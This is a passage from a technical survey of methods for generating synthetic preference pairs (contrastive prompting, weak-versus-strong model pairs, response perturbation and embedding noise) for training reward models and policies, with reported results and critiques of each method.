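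Yang and colleagues compared their method, RLCD, with RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), in which the generator answers the same prompt twice and a model then judges the two answers. They generated pairs with LLaMA 7B or LLaMA 30B, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a 7B policy. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with RLCD. In the last two columns, the other policy was trained on the same response pairs, but with labels from a LLaMA judge.

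| Task | Against RLAIF, 7B generator | Against RLAIF, 30B generator | Against RLCD pairs with judged labels, 7B | Against RLCD pairs with judged labels, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 84.8 | 60.3 | 86.0 | 54.6 |
| Helpful replies | 85.4 | 47.8 | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| Story outlines | 78.5 | 35.9 | 88.8 | 36.4 |

LLaMA 7B was evidently much better at writing a good and a bad reply when asked for each than at telling them apart afterwards. On harmlessness, the reward model trained on its judgments agreed with human labels only 35.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the reward model from RLCD reached 52.4%, barely better than guessing. Most of RLCD's advantage disappeared with the 30B generator. Human raters still found RLCD equal or slightly better on every task, including outlines, where GPT-4 preferred the model trained on LLaMA's judgments.

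### Contrasting models

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, varied the model as well as the prompt. In their method, ALMoST, each raw LLaMA model first sees a few sample conversations to imitate. Kim and colleagues assumed that a larger model would answer better than a smaller one, and that more or better samples would improve the answers. This let them rank five set-ups in advance:

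1. 30B, three carefully written samples
2. 30B, five ordinary samples
3. 13B, three ordinary samples
4. 7B, three ordinary samples
5. 7B, one ordinary sample

Five answers about ice would be ranked before anyone read them, and would yield ten pairs. The label is right if the 13B model mentions density and the 7B model with one sample says that cold things rise, but if their answers are swapped, the false one becomes the chosen response.

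Kim and colleagues tested the assumption by having GPT-4 compare each set-up with Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-tuned model, 160 times. The 7B model beat Alpaca 12 times with one ordinary sample and 12 times with three. The 13B model won 17 times and the 30B model 39 times. With the carefully written samples, the 7B model won 52 times, more than the 30B model with ordinary ones, and the 30B model won 77 times. Sample quality mattered most, and the number of samples hardly mattered. The five set-ups still rank in roughly the assumed order, but a label that separates the bottom two is close to random.

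The ranked pairs also had to be filtered. One filter removed replies with phrases such as "I don't know", along with pairs whose chosen response was both shorter than the rejected one and clearly below average length. Another kept only pairs whose assumed order matched the order given by a reward model trained on Stack Exchange answers. The final reward model matched 65.2% of human judgments of helpfulness. Without the first filter, it matched 55.5%, which is below the 59.4% matched by always picking the longer response.

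### Choosing the label first

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the preference label part of the instruction. A generator first writes one response to the prompt. The method then chooses whether a second response should be "more preferred" or "less preferred", and the generator writes it to fit that label. The instruction also includes the first response and a list of qualities to improve or damage, such as accuracy and coverage.

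Suppose the first answer is "Ice is less dense than liquid water, because water expands by about 9% when it freezes", and the label for the second is "less preferred". The generator might make the second answer less accurate by writing "Ice is less dense than liquid water, because air gets trapped in it when it freezes." This is close to perturbation, since the second answer depends on the first, but the generator can rewrite any amount of the first answer.

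Shen and colleagues describe the method as a trade between two kinds of error. A judge mislabels some ordinary responses. An instruction to write a worse response gives more reliable labels, but the response may be unlike anything the generator would normally write. They measure this shift by the ratio

$$w=\frac{\Pr(y_2\mid x,y_1,l,I)}{\Pr(y_2\mid x)}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $l$ is the planned label and $I$ is the instruction. A ratio near 1 means that the generator would have been about as likely to write $y_2$ without being told to. With contrasting prompts both responses have such a ratio, and the two multiply. RMBoost leaves the first response as an ordinary sample and so has only one. In their measurements its typical ratio was indeed closer to 1 than RLCD's. The ratio takes for granted that the planned label is correct, so it cannot reveal a generator that fails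 to make the response worse.

They used PaLM 2-L, a much stronger model than LLaMA 30B, to generate pairs from three datasets, and trained four small reward models on them. RMBoost's and RLCD's pairs both gave higher accuracy than RLAIF's in all twelve combinations of dataset and reward model. The largest gain was from 62.9% with RLAIF's judged labels to 73.4% with RLCD and 74.6% with RMBoost, but most gains were between 1 and 6 percentage points. Fixing the label by how the responses are generated could therefore still help with a stronger generator, and the choice between RLCD and RMBoost made less difference. RMBoost beat RLCD in seven of the twelve combinations, lost in four and tied in one, while using about 30% more tokens.

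Much of the method's benefit came from the list of qualities. When Shen and colleagues replaced it with a plain request for a "good" or "bad" response, accuracy on one dataset fell from 68.0% to 63.7%. The list also lets the dataset's maker partly control what a model learns from the pairs, although a generator told to make a response less accurate may change its tone too.

### Learning from two weak models

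Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair can be enough for the policy to learn from, even when the chosen response is no better than what the policy would write.

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_c$ and $y_r$ be the chosen and rejected responses. The hypothesis is that for some pairs with $\mu(x,y_c)>\mu(x,y_r)$, the chosen response is no better than what the policy can already write, yet preference training on the pair raises the quality of the policy's responses above $\mu(x,y_c)$. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response alone would not help, or would do harm. The hypothesis does not require every difference in quality to be useful.

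Suppose a policy already explains floating ice by density and gives the 9% figure. A 3B model answers "Because it is lighter than water", and a 1.5B model answers "Because it is cold." If the policy imitated the 3B model, it would lose its more detailed explanation. DPO only trains the policy to make the chosen answer, here the 3B model's, more probable relative to the rejected one, and the policy may do this by moving further towards physical explanations in general.

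Geng and colleagues first showed the effect by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word formatted as its own heading. When they reversed the pairs, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it barely changed. The pairs trained the policy to write more or fewer headings without specifying how many.

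The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8B model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The Tülu 3 developers had built their preference data from the responses of a pool of strong models, using GPT-4o as the judge, and the judging cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, replaced the pool with two small models from one family, and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

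| Preference data | Chosen generator's own score | Rejected generator's own score | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | | | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the judged data. Calling Qwen 3B "weak" can mislead, though, because it matches the policy only on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 to the policy's 31.2, so many chosen responses in mathematics were better than the policy's own. The Llama pair is clearer evidence that a weak model's responses can improve the policy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3B scored 75.7 and the policy 76.0, and training on the pair raised the policy's score to 81.5.

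Supervised fine-tuning did not produce these gains. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on Llama 3B's responses made the policy worse. Geng and colleagues also removed every response in UltraFeedback from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. The model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks before this training, 56.1 after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and 64.5 after DPO on the same pairs.

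To see how large the gap should be, Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o scored each model's responses from 1 to 5. The policy improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. Two datasets made the policy worse, both with chosen responses from the 72B model and rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. On these datasets, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is most harmful when even the rejected response is much better than what the policy writes, because training then pushes the policy away from good answers.

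### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the correct answer is "yes" when $\theta^*\cdot x\ge 0$ for some true direction $\theta^*$. Each model is also a direction, and its accuracy is $1-\alpha/180°$, where $\alpha$ is its angle to $\theta^*$. A student with 80% accuracy is 36° from $\theta^*$, and two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° from it.

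The stronger teacher's answer is chosen and the weaker one's is rejected. Where the teachers agree, the two halves of the pair cancel and the student learns nothing. Where they disagree, one of them must be right, and more often it is the stronger. With both teachers scaled to length 1, the average update to the student is proportional to

$$\theta_c-\theta_r$$

The component of this difference along $\theta^*$ is $\cos 54^\circ-\cos 72^\circ$, or 0.28. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one, even if both are poor. Fully imitating the stronger teacher would instead lower the student's accuracy to 70%.

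The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, which push the student sideways. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the three angles. Training can improve the student when

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0 n>0$$

where $n$ measures how far the sideways push reinforces errors that the student already makes. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so $n$ is usually close to zero. With these accuracies, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs to help.

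The theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. If the errors of all three models are unrelated, stopping at the best point raises the student only from 80% to about 80.2%, and training for far too long lowers it towards 57%. But if both teachers err in the same direction and the weaker one errs more, most of the sideways push cancels in the subtraction, and the student reaches about 87% at the best point. This supports taking both generators from one family, as Geng and colleagues do.

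Real generators also differ systematically in ways other than quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that responses from a fixed pair of models have habits that predict the label regardless of quality, and that training on them produces worse policies than training on data from many models.

### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used this method for its open Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the preference data for the "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, covers 200,000 prompts. In every pair, the chosen response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, and both include written reasoning. The developers filtered only the chosen responses, since a flawed rejected response may provide a useful contrast.

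The developers chose this design partly because judging works best with a varied pool of models, and few open models showed their reasoning. They had more models to draw on for the "Instruct" models, which answer directly. There they combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs labelled by a judge, and found that the two kinds complemented each other.

The developers tested the Think data on an early 7B version that averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The gains were mainly in mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The higher average persisted after a further stage of reinforcement learning, when a model trained with DPO averaged 74.1 and one trained without it averaged 71.9.

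This situation differs slightly from the one in the hypothesis, because Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, well above the policy. Imitating it still did harm, and the developers guess that its responses were weaker than the examples the policy had already learned from. The result does support the practical point that responses that are useless for imitation can still be useful in a pair. The pairs may also teach unintended behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts Olmo 3's Instruct data among the neutral-looking data that can pass on a habit of agreeing with the user.

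### What the gap consists of

A large model and a small one differ on average, but any two of their responses may differ a lot, a little, or in the wrong direction. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, therefore separate the gap between the generators from the gap within a single pair. They trained Nemotron 8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems. To measure the gap within a pair, a judge scored each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

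- whether it used the facts of the problem correctly
- whether the overall plan made sense
- whether each step followed from the one before
- whether the calculations were right
- how little padding it contained

They first varied the model that generated the chosen solutions, from 4B to 49B, while a 3B model always generated the rejected ones. As the chosen generator improved, the gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened on nearly every quality. The gap in how well the steps followed from one another grew from 0.96 points with a 7B generator to 2.08 with the 49B one. The policy's scores in science and code rose steadily, but its mathematics scores hardly changed, perhaps because it was already good at the subject.

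This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding of Xiao and colleagues that pairing the best of 200 samples with the worst trains a worse policy. They widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses by picking outliers from one model, whereas Lee and colleagues used a better generator for the chosen responses.

The gains can occur even when the chosen solution is wrong or the rejected one is right. Lee and colleagues took solutions from a single 4B model to one set of 3,500 problems and paired them in all four ways: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. The policy started at about 71.1% in mathematics, and all four datasets improved it, from 71.9% with wrong over wrong to 73.0% with right over wrong.

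Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the policy learns concerns the quality of the reasoning and not the final answer. This is plausible, since one solution about ice can reach "less dense" through sound steps and another by luck, and a pair made from them would still teach something. But the policy also improved on pairs that preferred a wrong answer to a right one, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which the label matters. When Geng and colleagues reversed their own pairs, the policy got worse. Some of the improvement in Lee and colleagues' experiment may come from DPO training on solutions of this kind, regardless of which one is labelled as preferred. Pairs with random labels would help to separate this effect from that of the label. The best and worst datasets also differ by only 1.1 points.

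The scores within pairs proved more useful for selecting data. Lee and colleagues started with 16,500 pairs of responses, each with one from a 32B model and one from a 3B model, and selected the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the widest score gap on one quality at a time. Training on 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on all of them. On hard mathematics problems, the results were within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set. Selecting by how well the steps followed from one another worked most consistently. However, 87% of the top 1,000 pairs on that measure were also in the top 1,000 for the overall plan, so the effects of the two measures are hard to separate.

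The experiment compares each selection with the full set but not with 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, so it gives stronger evidence that fewer pairs suffice than that the selection picked the right ones. Selection also reintroduces the judge, whose scores determine which pairs stay in the dataset, though the labels still depend on the generators.

### Checking the order on a sample

All these methods assume that the response from the better condition is better in most pairs. In the logistic regression example with unrelated errors, the stronger teacher is right in only about 61% of the cases where the two teachers disagree, and that is still enough to help. If labels are right with probability $q$, a reward model learns a smaller gap in score as $q$ falls towards 50%, as it does with a judge's soft labels, and it learns the wrong order when $q$ is below 50%.

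A dataset maker can estimate $q$ before training by drawing a random sample of pairs, hiding which condition produced each response, shuffling the order, and asking people or an unrelated judge to pick the better one. With 200 pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label their best dataset, it agreed with the labels based on model size in 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels, so replacing the disputed labels brought no overall gain.

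The checkers make mistakes too. If they are right with probability $h$, and their mistakes have nothing to do with those in the labels, the expected agreement is

$$a=qh+(1-q)(1-h)$$

If checkers are right 85% of the time, 74% agreement implies that about 84% of the labels are correct. This correction fails when the labels and checkers share a bias. For example, if the larger model writes longer answers and the checkers like long answers, agreement will be high whether or not the answers are better.

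The assumed order can also hold on average but be reversed for one kind of prompt. Suppose that half of the prompts are mathematics problems, where the large model's answer is better 90% of the time, and half are greetings, where it rambles and is better only 40% of the time. Its answer is better 65% of the time overall, but training on the greetings teaches the policy to ramble. It therefore helps to check each kind of prompt separately, and each step of an assumed ranking, such as the one between Kim and colleagues' two weakest set-ups. Where the order fails, the dataset's maker can drop those prompts, make the generating conditions differ more, or have a judge label that part of the data.

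## Building pairs by perturbing a response

Perturbation gives a dataset maker closer control than two separately written responses, because it changes one specified thing in an anchor response and keeps the rest. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take an anchor response, usually a good one.
2. Choose a type of change and how severe it should be.
3. Apply the change and leave the rest of the text alone.
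4. Check that the change took effect and that nothing else changed with it.
5. Assign the label that follows from the change.

Take the correct answer about ice as the anchor: "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. As water freezes, hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice, so the same mass fills about 9% more space." Three edits give three different pairs:

| Edit | Altered copy | Label |
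|---|---|---|
| Factual reversal | "Ice floats because it is more dense than liquid water. As water freezes, hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in a tight lattice, so the same mass fills about 9% less space." | Anchor is better |
| Removed reason | "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water." | Anchor is better |
| Changed formatting | The anchor's two sentences as bullet points, with "less dense" in bold | Tie |

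The factual reversal changes the text in three places, because changing only "9% more space" would create a contradiction. Both responses have 31 words and the same tone and layout, so they differ mainly in correctness.

Removing the reason works as intended, but it also cuts the answer from 31 words to 10, so training on the pair rewards length as well as explanation. The dataset maker could replace the removed sentence with one of similar length that explains nothing, or add pairs in which the rejected response is longer.

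The formatting edit needs a label that ordinary preference data lacks. A tie trains the reward model to give both responses the same score.

In the simple reward model from the first section, training depends only on the difference between the features of the two responses. For an anchor $y$ and an altered copy $y'$, that difference has two parts:

$$\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')=\delta_{\text{intended}}+\delta_{\text{side}}$$

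Side changes mostly average out if they are random but not if they are consistent, as with a judge's mistakes. If every edit deletes something, for example, the edited responses are consistently shorter. Faults already in the anchor appear in both responses, so a model learns little about them from the pair.

When the change is an improvement, the labels swap, as in CLAIR, which has a stronger model revise the policy's answers.

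### Rules, prompts and noise

The simplest way to change a response is with a fixed rule that a short program can apply, such as deleting a word, swapping a number or reordering sentences. Before researchers trained chatbots on preference data, they used such rules to train automatic metrics for translations and summaries. They dropped or swapped words in good sentences and trained the metrics to score the damaged copies lower.

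Rules take almost no compute to apply, and the dataset maker knows exactly which characters changed. But a program that deletes words at random might produce "Ice floats because it less dense than liquid water", a mistake that current language models rarely make. Rules remain useful for testing reward models, since stray quotation marks or extra spaces should not change a ranking.

A prompted language model can make changes that depend on meaning, but the dataset maker has less control over what else changes. A third approach adds random noise to a language model's numerical representation of the text instead of editing the text itself.

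### Prompting for mistakes

In judged data, the rejected response is sometimes as good as the chosen one. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, avoid this by prompting the policy to damage good answers from UltraFeedback. They use three types of error:

- **Correctness:** a wrong fact or calculation
- **Logic:** a contradiction, or a conclusion that does not follow
- **Hallucination:** an invented fact or concept

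The prompt contains the question, the answer, the name and description of one error type, and an instruction to return only the revised answer. A logic error in the answer about ice might be "Ice is less dense than water, so anything that floats must be frozen."

As one of two checks on the edits, Rao and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 72B whether each response contained the specified error. The number of responses it flagged rose after editing from 11,249 to 45,815 for logic errors, from 12,367 to 43,577 for correctness errors, and from 6,515 to 47,069 for hallucinations. Most edits therefore worked, but if the counts cover all of UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts, about a quarter to a third of the edits either failed or introduced errors that Qwen missed.

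The same model then scored 1,000 responses for structure, fluency, relevance, depth and consistency, with instructions to ignore factual errors. The edited responses averaged 6.7 to 6.9 out of ten, about the same as UltraFeedback's own rejected responses, so the edits had not ruined the writing. Comparing them with the anchors would have been more informative, though, because each edited response is paired with its anchor.

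The main training method was KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from individual responses marked good or bad, so it does not need pairs. The table gives averages over seven benchmark scores.

| Policy | Before training | After training on original UltraFeedback data | After training on perturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 49.1 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
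| Qwen 2.5 14B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 73.3 |

DPO gave a similar result. It raised the 7B model to 69.4 with the perturbed data and 64.8 with the original data.

Much of the improvement comes from TruthfulQA, which supplies two of the seven scores and consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. On one of those scores, Llama 3 8B rose from 36.2 to 55.0, while its average on the other five benchmarks fell by about 1.5 points. TruthfulQA suits this data unusually well because it compares the probabilities a model gives to true and false answers, and training on a true answer and a falsified copy adjusts those probabilities quite directly. The gains for Qwen 2.5 7B were broader, including a rise from 47.2 to 56.5 on MATH.

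Specifying the type of error helped only a little. The 7B model scored 68.5 when the prompt asked for errors without naming a type, 68.3 to 69.9 when it named a single type, and 70.2 with an equal mix of all three types. Simply asking for errors therefore accounts for about four of the six points gained.

The type of error did affect where the model improved. Mixing logic and correctness errors gave the best result on school mathematics, 79.8, but only 52.6 on the stricter TruthfulQA score. Mixing logic errors and hallucinations gave 77.5 on mathematics and 62.8 on TruthfulQA.

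Rao and colleagues also varied the severity of the errors, again without naming a type:

| Severity | Writing quality, ignoring facts (out of 10) | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 7.30 | 66.4 |
| Moderate | 7.05 | 67.4 |
| Major | 6.51 | 68.5 |
| Critical | 3.46 | 64.4 |

Major errors worked best. Critical errors, which left the answer almost entirely wrong, brought no real improvement over the untrained model's score of 64.3. Xiao and colleagues also got poor results when they used the worst of 200 samples as the rejected response.

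Edits from a more capable model also improve the policy more. Edits from a 1.5B model raised the 7B policy's score to 66.4, the policy's own edits raised it to 70.2, and edits from a 72B model raised it to 71.0.

### Training a model to make the errors

Prompting a large model for every edit becomes expensive. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He et al., 2026) used a large model for a small set of edits and then trained a smaller model to produce more. Each prompt consists of an image and a question. The policy learns to write out a series of named safety checks, such as confirming what the image shows or judging what the user intends, before it answers.

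Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the chosen responses and also produced 3,000 damaged ones. For each, Xu and colleagues picked one of five errors at random:

- leaving out a necessary check
- using a check that does not suit the request
- filling a check with content that does not match its name
- inventing facts about the image
- breaking the logical link between one check and the next

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on these 3,000 examples and sampled rejected responses from it, which gave 18,654 preference pairs. They then used DPO to train a 7B policy on the pairs, after it had learned the format through supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5-mini graded the policy's responses, and the share with top marks rose from 73.2% to 77.0% for safety, from 61.6% to 73.2% for helpfulness, and from 66.8% to 77.9% for rigour of reasoning.

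However, the trained perturbation model receives only the image and the question, so it does not write an altered copy of the chosen response. The resulting pairs resemble those built from a large and a small model's responses, except that the small model has been trained to fail in five specific ways. Any other difference between the 3B Qwen model's responses and Gemini's also predicts the label. Giving the perturbation model the chosen response as input would make the two responses in each pair more similar.

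The experiment compares a policy trained on these pairs with one that had no preference training. The result suggests that the pairs as a whole help, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the five errors and how much from the difference between the models.

### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

Damaged answers teach a reward model what should change its score. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add pairs that teach it what should not. Their method, CROME, divides the properties of a response into causal attributes, which determine its quality, and spurious attributes. They assume that the true reward has the form

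$$R^*(x,y)=f\big(x,C(y)\big)$$

where $C(y)$ contains only the causal attributes of response $y$.

Gemini 2.0 Flash listed five causal attributes for each preference pair in UltraFeedback, then rewrote the responses one attribute at a time, making the chosen response worse or the rejected response better. In one example, a user asks for a table with two causes of global warming, and the attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. One edit improves the rejected table by adding that greenhouse gases trap heat, and the improved table becomes the chosen response in a new pair.

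For the neutral pairs, they put two answers under an unrelated prompt and labelled them a tie. Suppose the full answer about ice and its ten-word version appear under "How do I renew a passport?" Neither is of any use, so neither should score higher. If the reward model still prefers the longer one, it must be responding to something other than helpfulness, such as length or technical vocabulary. Training then reduces that preference through the loss

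$$L_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. This is the soft-label loss from Constitutional AI with $q$ set to 0.5. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.81 when they are one point apart and 1.55 when they are three points apart.

To make the formatting edit in the ice example, the dataset maker has to think of formatting as a possible spurious feature. Neutral pairs with unrelated prompts don't require anyone to list such features. If some answers in the pool contain emoji and others don't, labeling these pairs as ties discourages a preference for emoji even if nobody thought of it.

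The rewriting produced about ten times as much data as the original set, and the neutral pairs added about as much as the original set contained. Srivastava and colleagues then discarded pairs that an ordinary reward model handled well. They kept a pair with a clear winner only if the model assigned the correct preference a probability below 80%, and a neutral pair only if the model's probability of preferring one response over the other fell outside 30% to 70%. The final training set, including the original pairs, was about 3.5 times the size of the original.

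The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other prompts. RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, and reWordBench repeats the test after changes that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and typos.

| Test | Original pairs only | RRM | CROME |
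|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| reWordBench | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |

CROME is slightly worse than the ordinary reward model on new pairs from UltraFeedback but clearly better on most data from elsewhere. This would be expected if the ordinary model relied partly on features that predict the label only in UltraFeedback. A test on held-out UltraFeedback pairs alone would have missed the improvement. Most of the gain is in safety, and RRM does better than CROME on difficult chat.

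A second design, in which the reward model takes both responses as input together, gained more, averaging 87.8% on RewardBench against 82.5% for RRM. Srivastava and colleagues used this version to pick the best of 32 responses to each prompt. GPT-4 rated CROME's pick better in 45% of cases, RRM's better in 22%, and the rest as ties. With the open model Gemma 3 27B replacing Gemini as the editor, the RewardBench average was 85.2%, so the method does not depend entirely on a strong editor.

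Adding any of the tested types of neutral pairs worked better than using the quality edits alone. Neutral pairs made with unrelated prompts gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best neutral pairs came from rewriting the rejected response to match the chosen one's content while keeping the rejected one's style. Simple paraphrases are riskier because the editor may change the meaning along with the wording.

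Srivastava and colleagues explain that ties built from unrelated prompts teach a reward model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A model could therefore learn all of these ties perfectly and still prefer bullet points among relevant answers. The tie made by editing the formatting of the answer about ice covers this case, so the two kinds of tie complement each other.

Which attributes are labeled causal or spurious also depends on the model that classifies them. In the global warming example, Gemini classified format and conciseness as causal, which is reasonable for a user who asked for a table, but both are spurious for many other prompts.

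Srivastava and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting where every attribute is either present or absent, that edits to causal attributes make spurious ones easier to ignore. With $k$ causal attributes, $\ell$ spurious ones and $m$ edited pairs, the bound on the reward model's error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}$$

Because $\ell$ appears only inside a logarithm, the number of pairs needed grows slowly with the number of spurious attributes. With five causal attributes, going from 100 to 10,000 spurious attributes about doubles the number of pairs needed to keep the second term the same. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Real edits break this assumption, for example when a clearer answer is also longer, which is one reason to include neutral pairs made from the edited responses.

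### Adding noise to a representation

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) creates new training pairs without generating any text. When Llama 3.1 8B processes a prompt and a response, its last layer produces an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The method, LENS, makes altered copies of these embeddings and trains a small reward model on them.

Adding noise directly to the 4,096 numbers hardly helped. LENS therefore uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two small networks. The encoder compresses an embedding into 16 numbers, and the decoder turns those back into 4,096. An extra term in the training loss keeps the compressed versions of chosen and rejected responses apart. The noise goes into the compressed version:

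$$\hat e=g(z+\eta),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $z$ is the compressed embedding, $\eta$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, $g$ is the decoder, and $\hat e$ is the new embedding. LENS makes several noisy versions of each compressed embedding, keeps the most probable ones and decodes them. Each new embedding keeps the chosen or rejected label of the original response.

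These labels are right only if the noise does not reverse the order. Let $r^*$ be the best reward function that a small network of this kind could learn. Tao and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$r^*(\hat e_c)-r^*(\hat e_r)\;\ge\; r^*(e_c)-r^*(e_r)-2L_r\big(L_g t+\varepsilon\big)^{\alpha}$$

The term $t$ limits the size of the noise and grows with $\sigma$ and the number of compressed dimensions. The autoencoder's reconstruction error is at most $\varepsilon$. The constants $L_g$, $L_r$ and $\alpha$ describe how sharply the decoder and the reward function can respond to a small change in input.

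A pair keeps its order when the original gap in reward is larger than the amount subtracted. If that amount is 0.5, a pair that starts two points apart stays at least 1.5 points apart, but a pair that starts 0.3 points apart could reverse. The noise also doesn't correct bad labels, so if the original pair is mislabelled, its copies usually will be too.

Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 pairs from each of two datasets and expanded them eightfold. For comparison, they had Llama write new responses and a reward model label them. That reward model had trained on more than 100,000 real examples, so the text methods benefited from that extra data. For the scores below, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and a separate, stronger reward model scored its picks.

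| Training data and reward model | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 pairs, small reward model | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Added text, small reward model | 1.73 | 1.11 |
| Added text, fully fine-tuned 8B reward model | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| LENS, small reward model | 2.20 | 1.48 |

LENS generated its data in 0.2 hours, 18 times faster than the 3.6 hours needed to generate the text. Including training, the totals were 0.4 and 5.2 hours. The autoencoder has about 0.5 million parameters, and the 8B model that wrote the text has 16,000 times as many. That comparison slightly favors LENS, because the 8B model still has to read each original response to produce its embedding.

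The amount of noise matters. With the dialogue data expanded fourfold, a noise variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96. A variance of 0.001 gave 1.63, probably because the copies were too similar to the originals, and a variance of 1 gave 1.51.

The main drawback of LENS is that its new examples are altered embeddings with no text to read, so it is hard to tell whether the noise has changed a response's accuracy, tone or length. DPO also needs tokens, so these pairs can train a reward model but not a policy directly. LENS can extend a small dataset with little compute, but it gives little control over what the reward model learns from the added pairs.

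### How edits go wrong

Edits often leave traces, such as the editor's vocabulary or a sentence that no longer fits the ones around it. If every edited response is rejected, a reward model can predict the label from these traces. The same problem arises when the chosen and rejected responses come from different generators. CROME reduces the problem for edited pairs by editing in both directions, so that some edited responses are chosen and others are rejected. A dataset maker could also have the same editor rephrase the anchor without changing its content, which would give both responses the editor's style.

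A model told to make a mistake may make one that it would never make otherwise. In one hallucination example from Rao and colleagues, the editing model changed a statement about atoms into one about tiny invisible fairies, and called it "fairy theory". In one of CROME's edits, greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. A policy would almost never write either error, so training against them changes little. A reward model can learn to reject such errors without getting better at spotting plausible ones, such as the claim that trapped air keeps ice afloat.

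Even the published examples often contain unintended changes. In one example from Rao and colleagues, the question asks for a paraphrase of a metaphor by Thoreau and whether his metaphors still apply to readers today. The logic edit introduces a misreading of the metaphor, as planned, but also deletes the paragraph that answers the second part. Their hallucination edits tend to be noticeably shorter than the originals. In the global warming example, the clarity edit removes the explanation of how gases trap heat, which makes the answer less complete as well as less clear. The conciseness edit adds padding, but also a correct explanation of infrared radiation, so the rejected answer is more informative than the chosen one.

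A program can easily catch changes in length or missing paragraphs, but detecting changes in tone or in another aspect of quality usually requires a reader or a judge.

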